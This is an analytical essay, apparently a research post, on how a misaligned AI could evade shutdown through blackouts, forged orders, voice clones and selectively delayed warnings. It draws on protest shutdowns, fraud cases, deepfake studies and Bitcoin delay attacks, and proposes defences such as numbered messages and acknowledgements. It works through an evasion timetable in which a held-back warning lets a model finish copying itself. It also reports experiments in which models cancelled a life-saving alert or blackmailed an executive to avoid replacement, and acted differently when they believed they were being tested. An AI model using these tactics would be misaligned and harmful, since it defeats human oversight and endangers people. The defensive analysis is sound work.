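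Hassanpour's explanation uses a threshold model, in which people join a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. Suppose a woman will go out if at least a quarter of her contacts are already protesting. She has 40 contacts online and six of them (15%) are protesting, so she stays at home. The blackout leaves her with eight neighbours, three of whom (38%) are protesting, so she goes. People who stay at home hold one another back, and cutting the network removes much of their influence. According to Slee, Hassanpour also proposed that the cut angered people who had no interest in politics and forced them to talk face to face.

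The same arithmetic can also work against a protest. If the three protesting neighbours had stayed in, the blackout would have left the woman with nobody to follow. Slee found Hassanpour's account possible but was not convinced by it. The timing also complicates the comparison, because organisers had already called for mass marches after midday prayers on Friday 28 January. Large crowds would probably have set out from mosques all over the city even with working phones.

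India has had many more shutdowns, which allows statistical comparisons. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns there were much more strongly associated with increases in violent protest than with increases in peaceful protest. He suggests that people who cannot communicate switch to tactics that need less coordination. This weakens the case that a blackout would produce an organised response. Containing an AI would take more planning than a riot, because particular orders would have to reach particular data centres.

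It is hard to tell how much of the violence the shutdowns caused. Miner (2025) found in *Strategic disruptions* that Indian authorities mostly impose shutdowns where the ruling party has less support, after opposition violence and before the military steps up its own. Many of these areas would probably have seen violence even without a shutdown.

Some evidence from India suggests that cutting off the internet can interrupt collective action as well as provoke it. Researchers working with the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed 22 million posts from a social network popular with Hindu nationalists. Hateful posts tended to precede attacks on Muslims and Christians, but this correlation disappeared when the authorities cut off the internet. The researchers take this as a sign that online speech was driving some of the violence, although a lost correlation does not by itself show how much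 total violence fell.

Losing the internet also doesn't reliably make people angry. *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India* describes an experiment in which 246 people agreed to go offline for 48 hours. The researchers expected this to turn them against shutdowns, but support rose slightly. Many participants had spent the time with their families. They had volunteered and knew when their connection would return, so they had much less to fear than people in a real emergency. But many people might still just wait for someone to fix an unexplained blackout during its first two days.

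Iran's January shutdown is the clearest reason not to rely on the Egyptian example. About a day and a half into it, the Romanian news site HotNews reported that it had failed, in *Blocarea internetului a avut efectul invers* ("Blocking the internet had the opposite effect", 2026). But the number of recorded protests soon fell. L'Orient-Le Jour (2026), using data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, gives 178 protests for 8 January, the day the government imposed the cut. The UK Home Office's *Country Bulletin Iran* (2026) gives the same institute's figures for 9 to 14 January as 116, 60, 22, 14, 7 and 0.

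The blackout alone did not cause this decline. Security forces were also shooting protesters, and the Home Office credits the crackdown with ending the protests. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 7,000 dead. The blackout also made protests harder to count, so the real decline may have been slower than the figures suggest. Nobody can separate the effects of the blackout and the shootings, but the blackout clearly helped the government in other ways. The UN mission found that it concealed the escalation and left people unaware of the scale of the violence elsewhere in the country. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that it severely hampered efforts to corroborate the killings.

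The government kept communicating during the shutdown. HotNews notes that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, posted on X at least twelve times on the first full day. The monitoring group NetBlocks, which the Home Office quotes, warned that the lack of other information was amplifying pro-government accounts and AI-generated fakes. A blackout that leaves the attacker able to communicate makes forgery easier, because fewer people can contradict the fakes.

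Long shutdowns have also delayed help from outside. During a shutdown in the Indian state of Manipur in 2023, videos of violence stayed hidden for almost 80 days. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer who campaigns for digital rights, told TIME that people elsewhere could have reacted sooner if they had seen the videos. According to ThePrint, the government in Syria's civil war followed shutdowns with more violence against civilians.

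The main difference between Egypt and Iran may be how their security forces acted. Egypt's army stayed practically neutral, while Iran's forces used the blackout to kill people out of sight. A misaligned AI might have no forces on the ground, in which case a blackout would give it time and secrecy but would not clear protesters from the streets. That time may be enough if the AI is copying itself to new servers.

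People facing an AI would also have a different task from protesters. Eight unconnected crowds can overwhelm a police force without a common plan. Staff at eight data centres could also unplug their machines without speaking to one another, but only if they already had instructions to do so. Rydzak et al. (2020), who studied protest movements in Africa, stress that strong existing organisation affects how movements respond to a shutdown. An engineer who had never discussed the possibility that an AI had caused the blackout would probably spend the first hour trying to restore the connection.

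### Finding another way to talk

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. Ukrainians had little trouble inferring an attack, since missiles were landing, but the United States, Britain and the European Union did not formally blame Russia until 10 May. The damage also reached Germany, where the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating power.

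Ukraine replaced the lost capacity in several ways. On 26 February its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service, and the first shipment arrived two days later. Ukraine's mobile operators began letting their customers use rival operators' networks. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors for customers across Europe.

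It is less clear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that the military had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. If so, the attack did limited harm because the attackers had not touched the landlines.

Ukraine could also get help from countries that were still functioning. Fedorov made his request on Twitter, and factories and aircraft elsewhere could supply the equipment. If an AI attacked networks everywhere, no functioning country would be left to help, and there would be no easy way to ask. But such an attack would be far harder than disabling one type of modem, and it would cut networks that the AI might need itself.

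Once electronic channels fail, people can switch to methods that an AI may be unable to reach. The American military encountered this problem in a 2002 war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. The Blue side, which represented the United States, knocked out Red's microwave towers and fibre-optic cables, expecting Red to switch to satellite and mobile phones that Blue could monitor.

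Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead, hid messages in the call to prayer, and launched aircraft using light signals rather than radio. Blue had cut the lines it knew about and could no longer listen in on Red's planning. Red then attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 of Blue's ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and restarted the exercise with tighter restrictions on Red.

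This was a single war game, and its couriers did not have to cross a real battlefield. Van Riper had also expected to lose his electronic links and had given his subordinates freedom to act on brief signals. A laboratory that had not prepared would do worse. Still, the exercise shows a serious drawback of a blackout for an attacker that depends on intercepting communications. An AI that could read every email in a ministry would not hear two officials talking in a car park, and it could not read a sealed letter until someone typed it into a computer.

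Couriers are slow, however. The Home Office bulletin mentions a video that reached the outside world only after someone travelled about 600 miles to upload it. A few drivers could carry shutdown orders to three nearby data centres in an afternoon, but not to three hundred on several continents.

Radio is faster and needs no cables or exchanges between the two ends, but an attacker with a transmitter can jam it or speak on the same frequency. Iran jammed Starlink's signals, and when this did not fully work, officials searched for terminals and confiscated them. An AI might manage the jamming, but to confiscate radios it would need a robot or a person willing to help.

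An attacker could also cut most lines and leave one open. Blue tried something like this to drive Red onto phones it could tap. Iran restored domestic websites before the global internet, which left people with services the government could monitor and censor. Unlike a discovered forgery, a cut gives people little reason to doubt whatever still works. A duty officer who has found the landline, mobile and email all dead may be too relieved to find one working messaging service to suspect it. Emergency plans could guard against this by naming a courier and a meeting place in advance and telling staff to use them even if one line comes back.

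## Whether people act on forged orders and imitated officials

An officer who finds one messaging service still working may trust it too readily, but a forged order succeeds only if the recipient takes the voice or text as real, accepts that the supposed sender has the authority to give the order, and then carries it out. A data-centre manager might believe that a minister is on the phone and still answer that ministers cannot order a shutdown. Or the manager might agree, and then find that the control system requires a second person's password. A better voice clone would not change the minister's powers or supply the password.

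### Telling a copy from a person

People's accuracy at spotting fakes varied widely in older experiments. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in many earlier studies of cloned voices, and *Is this real?* reports 58% to 89% in earlier studies of video. Most of those fakes were made with weaker tools than the ones now on sale.

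Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran the experiment closest to a forged phone call, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial service, using two short recordings of each. Then 304 listeners, who hadn't been told that some clips might be artificial, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. The typical listener mistook two different people with similar voices for the same person in only 11% of pairs, so a habit of answering "same person" doesn't explain the result.

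Another 300 listeners judged single clips as real or artificial, which was harder even though they knew that some were fake. They caught 60.8% of the clones and wrongly called 32.6% of the real voices artificial. Listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, and when the test was repeated with 50 more, they judged 70% of clones and 72% of real voices to be human. The team had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away some useful clues.

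Limited evidence suggests that people struggle to detect voice clones even when they know the speaker's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites an earlier study in which participants correctly recognised the cloned voice of a familiar professor in only 37% of cases.

Two experiments from 2026 report low scores that overstate how poorly listeners did. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who classified 37.5% correctly. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, but participants could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. The nine who had attended security training did about as badly as the rest. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark whichever parts of a recording sounded artificial. They marked 8.3% of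 the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the authentic speech. Each fifth of a second was scored separately, so a listener who marked one odd word in a ten-second fake got almost no credit. Every synthetic clip had some part marked by at least one listener, and listeners rated the synthetic voices lower for quality. They seem to have noticed something wrong without concluding that the whole recording was fake.

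*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used silent five-second video clips of people speaking in public, shown to an estimated 118 student volunteers over 232 sessions. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) used longer clips of public figures, with sound, shown to 195 people.

| Experiment | What people judged | People | Fakes caught | Genuine clips called fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
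| Barrington and colleagues | Cloned voices | 300 | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | Cloned voices | 50 | 42% | 38% |
| Chen and Goh | Video with sound | 195 | 72% | 21% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video | About 118 | 53% | 24% |

The two video results probably differ in large part because of the age of the fakes. Chen and Goh took theirs from sites such as YouTube, and these used older methods such as swapping a face or altering the lips. Shykula and colleagues generated whole scenes with seven recent models. In the same sessions, people caught 75% and 70% of the fakes in two collections of mostly face-manipulated clips, so the viewers were not unusually careless. They caught 25% of the fakes from the most convincing generator, about the rate at which they called real clips fake, which means they could not tell the two apart. However, the clips were silent and lasted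 only five seconds, so viewers had very little evidence to judge from, and *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports 80.8% overall accuracy from 24 people watching video.

Software did not reliably detect the fakes either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine automatic detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and the best scored about 70. Retraining that detector on output from one of the newer generators raised its score above 93 on three of the commercial models, but retraining it on output from another generator barely helped.

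In a real office, the false alarms may matter more than the misses. Suppose an emergency desk receives 10,000 calls, ten of them forged, and its staff judge them as accurately as the 300 listeners in the table. They would catch six forgeries and miss four, but they would also doubt about 3,260 genuine callers. No desk could work with that many false alarms, so the staff would soon stop acting on their doubts.

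Convincing fakes also make real voices less believable. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 genuine recordings in two tests. When the fakes were generic AI voices, which listeners spotted fairly easily, they judged 81% of the genuine recordings to be human. When the fakes were voice clones, they judged only 62% to be human. An AI that flooded a ministry with good forgeries might therefore benefit even if nobody obeyed them, because staff would start to question real orders.

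The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake, and most knew they were looking for fakes. A duty officer does not expect a fake, but can ask questions and has some idea of what the caller would normally want. The laboratory results therefore support only the narrow conclusion that a forger can usually fool listeners and often viewers. They provide little evidence about whether anyone would then follow the caller's instructions.

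### The bank transfers

On 23 February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Open's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), which quotes the judge's seizure order, the sender claimed that Intesa wanted to buy a foreign bank but had to do so through Fideuram, because the market regulator would block the deal if it leaked. Molesini found this believable because a leak had stopped another acquisition months earlier.

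Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, reports that Molesini noticed the message came from an unfamiliar number but was reassured by its familiar tone. He then received a phone call in the AI-generated voice of a lawyer at an international firm. Adnkronos' *Truffa da 36 milioni di euro su WhatsApp* reports that Molesini knew the lawyer. The caller got him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that appeared to carry Messina's signature.

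On the same day, another impostor told Fideuram's head of treasury that Molesini would soon ask for urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, he seemed to confirm what the treasurer had already heard. By then the treasurer was dealing with the real chairman, who was passing on a false order in good faith, so being able to spot a cloned voice would not have helped.

Eleven transfers worth €95 million left the bank in three days. On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money reported it as suspicious. According to Open, that warning helped expose the fraud, while Adnkronos credits Fideuram's own security systems. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that €36 million is still missing, while the judge's order gives the figure as €39.5 million. By either figure, the authorities and banks recovered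 more than half of the $108 million in the headlines.

Only the lawyer's voice was AI-generated. The rest of the deception used text messages and forged paperwork, and criminals had used the same story years before. Williams describes a ring that posed as executives and talked employees into paying for "secret" takeovers. One of its members was sentenced to prison in the United States in 2018.

The 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup relied more heavily on deepfakes. An employee in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million (£20 million) after a video call with what Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* calls "a tableful of deepfaked executives". The employee had been suspicious of the first email, which mentioned a secret transaction, but looked for confirmation on the call the criminals had set up and was reassured by seeing familiar colleagues.

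In 2025, according to Reuters, fraudsters copied an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. He later got the money back.

### The surrender video and the false Rubio

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website. It appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. There are no reports of any unit laying down its arms because of it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, call the attempt a near miss that failed largely because the video was poor.

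The fake video of Zelensky faced obstacles besides its poor image quality. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, and Zelensky quickly recorded a real video dismissing it. Soldiers would also have had to believe that a president who had spent three weeks urging them to fight had changed his mind. A 2026 video generator would fix the visual flaws but not remove these obstacles.

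In June 2025 someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and used AI to imitate his voice and writing style. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department warned its diplomats in early July. An American official described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. It is hard to say why they failed, because the recipients may have recognised a fake, or may have believed the voice and not replied. The case also doesn't show whether a foreign minister would have carried out a serious request, since the impostor seems to have asked mainly for a conversation.

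### Why some forgeries worked

The clearest difference is between private and public messages. The Fideuram impostors had to convince only two people, and the demand for secrecy kept those two from asking anyone else. The surrender video went to a whole country, including Zelensky, who knew for certain that it was false. A public forgery gives anyone who knows it is false a chance to correct it, as long as they can still communicate. In a blackout, or on a network that an AI controlled, Zelensky's reply might never have reached the public.

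The kind of request probably mattered too. A transfer is an ordinary act for a treasury department, even when the amount is unusual, and banks do buy other banks in secret, whereas surrender would have been extraordinary. The fraudsters also said the deal was confidential, which could make an unusual number and a request outside normal procedure look like discretion.

Urgency helped the criminals because they needed very little time. At Fideuram the first money left on the day of the first message, and two days of checking would have stopped the whole scheme. An AI using a forged order to delay a shutdown might need even less time, if it could finish copying itself elsewhere in the meantime.

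These cases are few, and the way they came to light makes them unrepresentative. A company that finds money missing has to investigate, but an employee who hangs up on an impostor may tell nobody. A forgery that succeeds without leaving a loss in the accounts may never be discovered. The cases show that forged instructions sometimes work on experienced executives, but not how often.

### Hawaii's missile alert

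On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with an instruction to take shelter and the words "This is not a drill". There was no doubt about the sender, because the alert came from the real authority through the real warning system.

According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, the error began when a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by phoning the warning officers and pretending to be from US Pacific Command. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also included the phrase "this is not a drill". Other officers understood that it was a test, but one took it as real and was able to send the live alert alone, by selecting it and clicking to confirm.

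Many people obeyed. Families hid in bathtubs and windowless rooms, and some parents lowered children into storm drains. Others tried to check first, and emergency phone lines jammed. Some noticed that most of the outdoor sirens were silent, which was good evidence against an attack. But waiting for more evidence could have been fatal if the missile was real, and taking shelter would do little harm by comparison. The warning was also plausible, because the state had begun testing an attack siren the month before, amid tension with North Korea.

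The alert went out at 8:07, and the agency knew almost at once that it was a mistake. The governor learned that it was false within about two minutes. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 but did not send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Staff had no prepared message for a false alarm, and they consulted the federal emergency agency about which kind of message to use. The networks were working throughout, and nobody was interfering. An AI inside the warning system could have blocked the correction, or sent a second alert calling the correction a mistake.

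A forgery may still influence people after a correction reaches them. Clark and Lewandowsky showed 275 people a video of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe, and asked them to rate his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). People who saw the deepfake with no warning rated his guilt at 2.14 on average. The average was lower, at 0.62, among people told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, but it was −0.29 in a comparison group that could not hear the confession. Even participants who believed the warning often relied on the confession. The official was invented and viewers had little else to judge by, so some may have treated the video as a clue in a story. Still, the result suggests that a forged confession by an engineer who had raised the alarm could damage the engineer's credibility even after everyone knew it was fake.

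In the same experiment, some people saw a genuine video labeled as a deepfake, and they became noticeably more inclined to think it was fake. A later experiment with a different video found no clear effect of this kind. If false labels work even some of the time, an AI could discredit a real warning by forging only a label.

### From payments to shutdown orders

Evidence from fraud against companies probably overstates how easily an attacker could forge a particular military or emergency order, because criminals can choose among thousands of firms and need only one to pay. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a gang that tried 200 companies would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, while an AI that needed one specific commander or data centre to obey would have only a 1% chance.

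Requests of this kind are also rarer than payment requests. A treasurer makes payments every day, but a data-centre operator may never have received a government order to shut down machines or restart them after a shutdown, and so would have more reason to check. Armed forces expect enemies to send false orders and train people to check orders using set procedures. In Hawaii, by contrast, the procedure let one person alert the whole state.

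But stricter rules help only when people follow them. Fideuram was a bank with a treasury department and security systems, but its chairman still arranged the deal over WhatsApp. The Rubio impersonator chose Signal because officials do talk there. In an emergency, senior people are likely to use whichever phone is closest, and subordinates will feel pressure not to delay them with questions. An AI that had been reading an organisation's email would also have much better information than most criminals start with. It could refer to yesterday's meeting, choose a time when the usual contact was asleep, and perhaps answer when someone called back to check.

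The comparison with fraud is weakest when the AI needs people to do nothing. Criminals had to get Arup's employee and Fideuram's treasurer to take an unusual step, and payment controls exist to catch unusual steps. A misaligned AI that is already running may need only to send the emergency desk a false all-clear. Neither the experiments nor the cases included such a message. People would probably follow it more readily than a request for €95 million, since the desk would have nothing to approve and nobody would have to break a rule.

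## Delaying or withholding chosen messages

An AI that wants an emergency desk to do nothing could hold back a laboratory's genuine warning until it is too late to act on, and let every other message through. With this tactic, called selective delay, the AI may not have to forge an all-clear. It only stops messages, as in a blackout, so it does not have to imitate anyone, but the channel still appears to work, as it does with a forgery.

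The late warning still carries a valid signature. The desk can detect the delay by comparing the times of sending and arrival, but emails are often late for innocent reasons, such as a spam filter or an overloaded server. Staff who discover a late email will probably report it to the IT department as a technical fault, whereas a forged order would give them strong evidence of an attack.

The attacker has to choose the right message. An AI that can read the mail could recognise a warning by its contents. If the laboratory encrypts its mail, the AI would have to guess from the sender, recipient and time, and might hold back a harmless message while letting the warning through.

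### Five hours out of six

Suppose a laboratory discovers at 09:00 that a model will finish copying itself to outside servers at 15:00. Officials have six hours to shut it down and need a two-hour meeting to decide.

| Time | If the warning arrives at once | If the AI holds it for five hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | The desk receives the warning and the meeting starts | The laboratory sends the warning, but the desk receives nothing |
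| 11:00 | Officials order the shutdown | The desk sees nothing unusual |
| 14:00 | The model is already off | The warning arrives and the meeting starts |
| 15:00 | The deadline passes harmlessly | The model finishes copying itself during the meeting |
| 16:00 | | Officials order the shutdown, an hour too late |

The meeting has to start by 13:00, so any delay of more than four hours is enough. The AI could also split the delay across several messages, so that no single delay would look remarkable. If the warning has to pass from the laboratory to the desk, then to a minister's office, and then to a data centre, holding each of the three messages for 81 minutes would delay it by just over four hours.

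Releasing the warning at 14:00 is safer for the AI than deleting it, because a missing message is harder to explain than a late one. If the laboratory later asks whether the warning arrived, the desk will truthfully say yes.

The plan fails if people break from their routine. Officials who see at 14:00 that they have one hour left may skip the meeting, and a worried engineer may phone at 09:30 to ask why nobody has replied. The AI would then have to block the call or imitate the person answering it, losing the main advantage of a simple delay.

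### Delaying and splitting Bitcoin's network

The best measurements of selective delay come from Bitcoin, a digital currency in which thousands of computers, called nodes, jointly keep a record of payments. About every ten minutes, a participant adds a batch of payments, called a block, and the nodes pass it to one another. A node that hasn't received the latest block has an outdated record.

Gervais, Ritzdorf and colleagues (2015), in *Tampering with the Delivery of Blocks and Transactions in Bitcoin*, tried to withhold blocks from five test nodes for at least 20 minutes each. They succeeded in 2,364 of 2,849 attempts (83%) and had about a 40% chance of withholding five blocks in a row. They did not split the network, and the victims stayed connected to honest nodes. In a separate test, an attacker with 80 connections succeeded 57% of the time against nodes with 40 connections, but only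 21% against nodes with 200.

In *Hijacking Bitcoin*, Apostolaki, Zohar and Vanbever (2016) compared delaying blocks with splitting the network in two. When they intercepted half the connections of one of their own nodes, the node was behind the rest of the network 63% of the time. Intercepting all of them raised this only to 85%. They estimated that an attacker could isolate 47% of the computing power that produces blocks by diverting traffic for just 39 ranges of internet addresses. But splitting the network requires cutting every connection between the two sides. When they split a test network and let it recover, the rate of discarded blocks was back to normal once 1% of all connections crossed the divide.

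The victims of a split are much more likely to notice. Apostolaki and colleagues call this attack "highly visible", because nodes lose contact with everyone on the other side. Blocks also arrive more slowly. A side with 47% of the computing power would produce a block about every 21 minutes instead of every ten.

In the more effective version of the delay attack, the victim's connections stayed open and its logs showed no error. The silence could also have been due to chance, because blocks appear at random. If the average wait is ten minutes, about one wait in seven will exceed 20 minutes, and Gervais and colleagues mention one natural gap of almost 99 minutes. To be sure something was wrong, the victim would have had to compare its records with those of a node that wasn't under attack, which is how the researchers measured the effect.

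Delaying the whole network is much harder than delaying one node. In a simulation by Apostolaki and colleagues, all the network companies in the United States acting together raised the share of discarded blocks from about 1% to 24%, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure above 30%. The companies in either China or Germany, acting together, raised it to at most 5%. The main block producers each connect through several internet providers, which also protects the rest of the network. If this carries over to other networks, selective delay would be useful to an AI for holding up one laboratory but not a whole country.

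These experiments used software from 2015 and 2016, when Bitcoin nodes exchanged unencrypted messages. Apostolaki and colleagues' attacker also had to alter some of those messages, which authentication would have made much harder. Gervais and colleagues' attacker offered blocks and then did not send them, without altering any messages. But the victims were programs that would wait 20 minutes before requesting the block from another node, whereas a duty officer might try another source after five.

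### The cancelled alert

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that tested whether AI models would themselves stop a warning. It put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model could use a function intended for drills to cancel the alert that would bring help. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports that most of the models cancelled it, some in up to 94% of runs.

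*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling the set-up "extremely contrived". The researchers threatened the model with replacement, gave it a goal that conflicted with the executive's, and left it only a choice between failure and harm. The experiment tested whether a model would cancel an alert when given an obvious way to do so, but not whether it could pick out one warning among thousands of messages or hide what it had done.

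Later models differ greatly in how often they cancel the alert. *From 8B to Frontier*, a retest from 2026, ran the scenario 100 times per model. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the alert every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 91% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86% and Kimi K2.6 in 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cancelled it in at most 1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 emailed other people about the emergency in every run. Telling DeepSeek V4 Pro not to jeopardise human safety reduced its rate to 10–13%.

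The low rates are encouraging, but some models may have recognised a famous test. Anthropic withheld full results for this scenario and two related ones from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the original blackmail scenario, VentureBeat reports, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of runs where it thought it was being evaluated.

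*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, and suggests that developers now train their models to refuse these well-known cases. It calls for harder, less public tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the company's evaluation, but says the company's audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic action by a model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested a new scenario and found covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs with one model, 1 of 20 with another, and none of 200 across ten others.

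Another experiment comes closer to selective withholding, because the agents could delete individual messages while the rest of the system kept working. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) had agents monitor staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee who had found evidence of fraud messaged a colleague for help, saying they were bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the agent to suppress everything that employee had sent that day.

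Twelve of the 16 models deleted messages in at least one of their ten runs, for a total of 105 of 160 runs. GPT-5.2, o3 and two Claude models never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help in every run. The agents had instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits, so the experiment is better evidence of what a criminal could do with such an agent than of what an AI would do for its own aims.

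### Making a delay visible

**Numbered messages** are the simplest remedy. If the desk receives message 41 and then message 43, it knows that 42 is missing. Bitcoin has this built in, since each block identifies the one before it, so the victims in Gervais and colleagues' study could discover a gap when a later block got through. But if message 42 is the warning and the laboratory sends nothing else that day, the desk will see no gap that day. The signature must also cover the number, or the AI could change 43 to 42.

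Acknowledgements let the sender notice the delay. If the laboratory expects a reply within 15 minutes and gets none, it calls again, whether the AI held back the warning or the reply. The Two Generals problem matters little here, because the laboratory only needs a reason to call again, not certainty that the warning arrived.

The desk should sign its acknowledgements so that the AI cannot forge them. A person who has read the warning should send them, because an automatic reply from a mail server shows only that the server has the message. Somebody also has to notice when an acknowledgement fails to arrive. Staff may not notice at once, as happened when thieves suppressed the payment confirmations in the Bangladesh Bank theft.

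**Scheduled test messages** can reveal that the last message is missing if each test includes the number of the latest message sent. Suppose the laboratory sends its warning as message 42 at 09:00. The hourly test at 10:00 lists 42 as the latest message, but the desk has received messages only up to 41. It phones the laboratory, and the meeting can start nearly three hours before it has to. If the AI also withholds the test, the desk will notice at 10:11, after the same 11-minute allowance for delivery and clock error as in the earlier example of a daily report.

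A test that shows only that the line is working cannot detect withheld messages. Gervais and colleagues' attacker kept answering the victim's routine connection checks while withholding the block. Apostolaki and colleagues therefore suggest that nodes include recent block data in their regular signals. Tests also have to be frequent enough for the decision at stake. With four hours to spare, a test every three hours would be enough, but a daily one usually would not.

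With these measures in place, the AI can no longer hide a long delay just by holding back the warning. Blocking the tests too would create a small blackout that the desk can see, and forging them would require the laboratory's signing key.

All of this depends on a deadline after which silence counts as a fault, and honest messages sometimes miss deadlines. Gervais and colleagues downloaded 400 blocks over a fast line and a slow one. Blocks took an average of 1.55 seconds on the fast line and 72 seconds on the slow one, where 0.5% took longer than the 20 minutes that Bitcoin allowed. A much shorter limit would have caused more false alarms on the slow line, while the existing one let an attacker on the fast line delay a block by almost 20 minutes without the delay counting as a fault. They recommend basing each deadline on the size of the message and the speed of the line.

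If 0.5% of hourly tests were late, one laboratory would have about 44 false alarms a year, and 20 laboratories would have more than two a day. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of a real attack each year, fewer than one alarm in 4,000 would come from a real attack, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Waiting for two missed tests in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every five years per laboratory, but only if the failures were independent, and one broken server can delay several tests. Waiting would also give the AI another hour. An AI could also spend weeks delaying harmless messages until the staff gave up and extended the deadline.

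A desk should therefore respond to silence with a phone call first, since it can tolerate 44 unnecessary calls a year but not 44 unnecessary shutdowns. If the call fails, the desk could try two of the duty officer's colleagues and then three more. Gervais and colleagues propose a similar procedure in which a node that misses a payment record asks two other nodes, then three, and so on. They calculate that with 30-second deadlines the node would almost certainly have the record within five minutes, even if 95% of the offers to supply it came from the attacker. The desk's version works only if the AI does not control all the colleagues' phones.

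## How long falsified communications go unnoticed

An attacker that forges messages risks discovery with each one, because any call between colleagues could reveal the tampering. Covert corruption therefore works better than a blackout only if it stays hidden until the attacker has what it needs.

If each forgery in a campaign has an independent chance *p* of exposure, the chance that at least one of *n* forgeries is exposed is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, this comes to about 18% for ten forgeries, 64% for fifty and 87% for a hundred. If better forgeries reduce *p* to 0.2%, an attacker can send a hundred with about the same risk as ten at 2%.

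An AI that wants to delay a shutdown by one afternoon might need fewer than ten forged messages. Misleading several ministries, laboratories and data centres for months would take hundreds, and by this arithmetic the attempt would almost certainly fail.

The model's weak point is its assumption that each forgery has the same, independent chance of being exposed. Suppose half of all offices check their messages and expose 4% of forgeries, while the other half never check and expose none. The average is still 2%, but the chance of exposing at least one of a hundred forgeries sent to the same office falls to 49%, because an office that never checks will miss the hundredth as easily as the first. Lies can also depend on one another, which makes later ones riskier for the liar. A German operation in the Second World War illustrates both effects.

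### The Englandspiel

From March 1942, German intelligence used the radios of captured British agents in the occupied Netherlands to send false reports to London. The agents belonged to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), set up to arm and organise resistance in occupied Europe. The deception, known as the Englandspiel ("England game"), went on for about twenty months before two escaped prisoners told the Allies about it.

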